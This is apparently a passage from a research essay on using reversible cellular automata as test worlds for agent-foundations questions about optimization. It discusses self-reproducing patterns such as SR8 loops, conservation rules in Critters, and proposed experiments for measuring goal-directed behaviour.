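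*100 dinners and a workshop*, a post about artificial agents, likewise covers only physical systems that maintain themselves by getting rid of excess heat. It excludes algorithms simulated on a computer, and so would exclude the inhabitants of any automaton. But the inhabitants of a reversible automaton, unlike those of Life, at least face a problem similar to getting rid of heat.

### What people have built in reversible automata

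A reversible test world is useful only if it can contain interesting machines. Morita's *Reversible computing and cellular automata* surveys many of them. In one two-dimensional automaton with 81 states per cell, a single travelling signal can run a whole computer. The computer stores each number as the position of a marker, which the signal pushes or pulls one cell at a time. A reversible world can't simply halt, so when the computation ends, the signal leaves through an exit and the markers' positions record the answer. Another reversible automaton, with 99 states, can synchronize a row of *n* cells in 3*n* steps.

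Patterns can also reproduce themselves in a reversible automaton, as the "worms" and "loops" do in SR8, which Morita and Katsunobu Imai published in 1996. Hori, Imai and Morita explain how SR8 works and extend it to three dimensions in *3次元可逆自己増殖セルオートマトンについて* ("On three-dimensional reversible self-reproducing cellular automata").

Each cell of SR8 has five parts, one in the centre and one for each of its four neighbours, and each part has eight possible states. At every step, neighbouring cells exchange the parts that face each other, and then a table determines each cell's new state. The table lists 765 transitions, all with different results. Both the exchange and the table lookup can be undone, so the rule is reversible.

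A worm is a wire that carries signals from its tail to its head. Pairs of signals form commands:

```
AA    the head grows straight ahead
AB    the head turns left
AC    the head turns right
```

As the head grows, the tail shrinks one cell at a time. Before a piece of the tail disappears, the worm converts that piece's shape into a command. If the tail bends left, for example, it produces AB, which travels along the wire and later makes the head turn left. Because the command preserves the information about the bend, the worm can crawl without losing information or leaving a trail. If it also carries a command to branch, it can reproduce indefinitely, as long as it doesn't run into itself.

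A loop is a closed wire. The command DB makes it grow an arm from one corner. The loop then converts its own shape into commands and sends them down the arm, where they build a daughter loop. Afterwards, the arm separates from the mother. In a modified version, each daughter is turned by 90 degrees, so the loops collide after four generations unless the mother carries extra commands that steer the daughters elsewhere. In the three-dimensional version, a single loop can produce a chain of linked loops.

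### Copying without garbage

These patterns reproduce without leaving garbage, whereas Toffoli's reversible simulation of Life needs a new layer of records at every step. They can do this because copying onto blank cells merges no configurations, just as an XOR gate can copy a bit onto a clean one. If the first loop has one of 1,024 equally likely shapes, the grid has 10 bits of entropy, and it still has 10 bits when there are a hundred loops.

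The loops use up blank space. In principle, a machine could recover that space by "uncopying" the daughters, just as Bennett's machine uses one random tape to blank six identical ones. On a finite grid, recurrence eventually brings back the single loop anyway.

Some constructions in a reversible automaton do have to leave something behind. In the automaton of *Two-state, Reversible, Universal Cellular Automata in Three Dimensions*, two two-cell gliders can never merge into a single four-cell glider. If they could, a lone four-cell glider would have to split in two when time runs backwards, but it keeps moving intact. Three two-cell gliders can produce a four-cell glider, because the two-cell glider that remains carries the information needed to reverse the collision.

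### Would a replicator in Critters need food?

In the forum discussion of Life and Critters, the commenter who mentioned Life's simpler rule also said that a self-replicator in Critters would have to be fed. This is correct, but because Critters conserves particles, not because it is reversible. A 50-particle pattern needs another 50 particles to make a copy of itself, and Critters never creates any. SR8 is also reversible, but it doesn't conserve the amount of wire, so its loops can grow into empty space.

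Conservation doesn't always require a separate food supply either. Fujita, Morita and colleagues (2001), in *Number conservingなセル空間での自己増殖* ("Self-reproduction in a number-conserving cell space"), adapted Christopher Langton's 1984 self-reproducing loop to a rule that conserves the sum of all cell values. Values can range from −195 to 200, and an empty cell has the value 40. If one loop becomes two and all the other cells still hold 40, each loop must have the same total as the empty cells it replaced, so some of its cells must be above 40 and others below. The loop gets its material by rearranging what the empty cells already contain. Fujita and colleagues don't claim that this rule is reversible, but they cite a 1999 thesis by Takuya Washio on self-reproduction in automata that are both conserving and reversible.

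In a reversible world, a replicator needs material that is orderly as well as plentiful. Suppose a replicator of 100 two-state cells sits in completely random surroundings, where about half the cells are live, so there is plenty of material for more copies. Two copies in given places fix the states of 200 cells, but the pattern supplies only 100 bits, so the counting bound limits the probability of success to 2^(100 − 200) = 2^(−100). Allowing the two separate copies to be anywhere on a grid of a million cells raises the limit by a factor of about 2^39, to less than one chance in 10^18.

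So the commenter's replicator in Critters would need both a supply of particles and some order in its surroundings, such as known empty space or particles in known positions. Greene's replicator in Life also needs empty space, but only because debris would damage it. No counting argument rules out a sturdier replicator in Life that turns random debris into copies of itself.

### Altair's later list of systems

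In a later post, *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, Altair describes four types of mathematical models of events over time. In a stochastic process, each new state depends partly on chance. A measure-preserving system keeps the sizes of sets of states constant in a certain sense, and much of the theory is about how thoroughly the system mixes them. A topological system includes a notion of closeness between states. The fourth type is a computer with an endless tape.

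Reversible automata on finite grids are measure-preserving, because each step maps any set of configurations to a set of the same size. Altair suggests that if a system inevitably mixes up its states, nobody can optimize them. However, two of his examples show that a system can be mixing without being reversible, or reversible without being mixing. The first doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. This mixes the numbers thoroughly, but it isn't reversible, since 0.1 and 0.6 both become 0.2. The second turns a circle by a fixed irrational fraction of a full turn. This is reversible, but points on the circle stay the same distance apart, so there is no mixing. Even in a system that mixes, an agent may have a long time to act before the mixing is complete.

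Altair also writes that any definition of optimization based on attractors, such as Flint's, needs a topological system. An automaton counts as one if we treat two configurations as close when they agree on a large area around the centre of the grid. A reversible automaton can therefore belong to two of his types of system at once, and he notes that the boundaries between types are often unclear in practice.

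None of the four types, as mathematicians usually define them, lets an agent act on the system from outside. Automata avoid this problem because the agent is already part of the system. The post doesn't discuss cellular automata, though, and Altair isn't mainly looking for a single framework. He expects different theorems to be useful in different situations, which is also a reason not to choose one automaton for every purpose.

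### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures steering or optimization in a reversible automaton. The results on steering are theorems and calculations. Morita and his colleagues built machines that show what is possible, but they did not measure how well those machines reach a target from varied starting states.

The closest experimental work uses Lenia, an automaton whose cells take continuous values. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes an automated search for patterns that behave like simple agents. A commenter on Altair's 2022 post recommended this line of work because continuous automata seem to support more robust agents and let researchers search efficiently by following gradients. But Lenia isn't reversible, because its rule clips cell values to the range from 0 to 1.

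*100 dinners and a workshop* suggests that an experiment could measure whether changes to one part of a system can still be recovered from its effects much later. In the post's thought experiment, a robot follows instructions on a punched tape to build an AI, which then beams a chosen radio pattern at Pluto. Random changes to most parts of the tape either do nothing or ruin the project, but changes to the part that specifies the pattern can still be recovered from the broadcast a century later. The post takes this lasting correlation as a sign of a goal.

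In a reversible automaton, any change to the starting configuration changes every later configuration somewhere, so the experimenter would have to examine the target alone. Even then, the experimenter can mistake a clean cell for a goal. In the small retargetable machine with one instruction bit and one clean bit, changing either bit changes the final target. Repeated runs would distinguish the two kinds of bit. If the machine sets 100 targets using one instruction bit and 100 clean bits, changing the instruction bit affects all 100 targets, while changing a clean bit affects only one.

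### Matching the world to the question

Life suits questions that don't involve supplies or waste. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, also by Altair, asks whether one can tell from a single state that optimization will follow. Researchers could test a proposed method on Life's many known machines, only some of which tidy, copy or build things. Lenia is probably better for finding new agents because it is easier to search.

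A reversible automaton is better for studying what an agent has to consume or remember, and how long it can keep going. In SR8 an agent can grow wherever there is blank space, so a researcher can study what handling information requires separately from any need for material. In Critters, the supply of material is also limited. Schaeffer's automaton suits questions about whether an agent can control everything in a region. Studying how an agent preserves its memory despite noise requires either an irreversible rule such as Toom's or a reversible rule with clean cells arriving from outside.

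A definition of optimization should be tested in both Life and a reversible automaton, because one that works only in Life probably relies on erasure. For a proposed machine, a reversible automaton is the stricter test, because a cleaner that works there must have somewhere to put the entropy it removes, a problem the designer of a cleaner in Life may never have had to consider.
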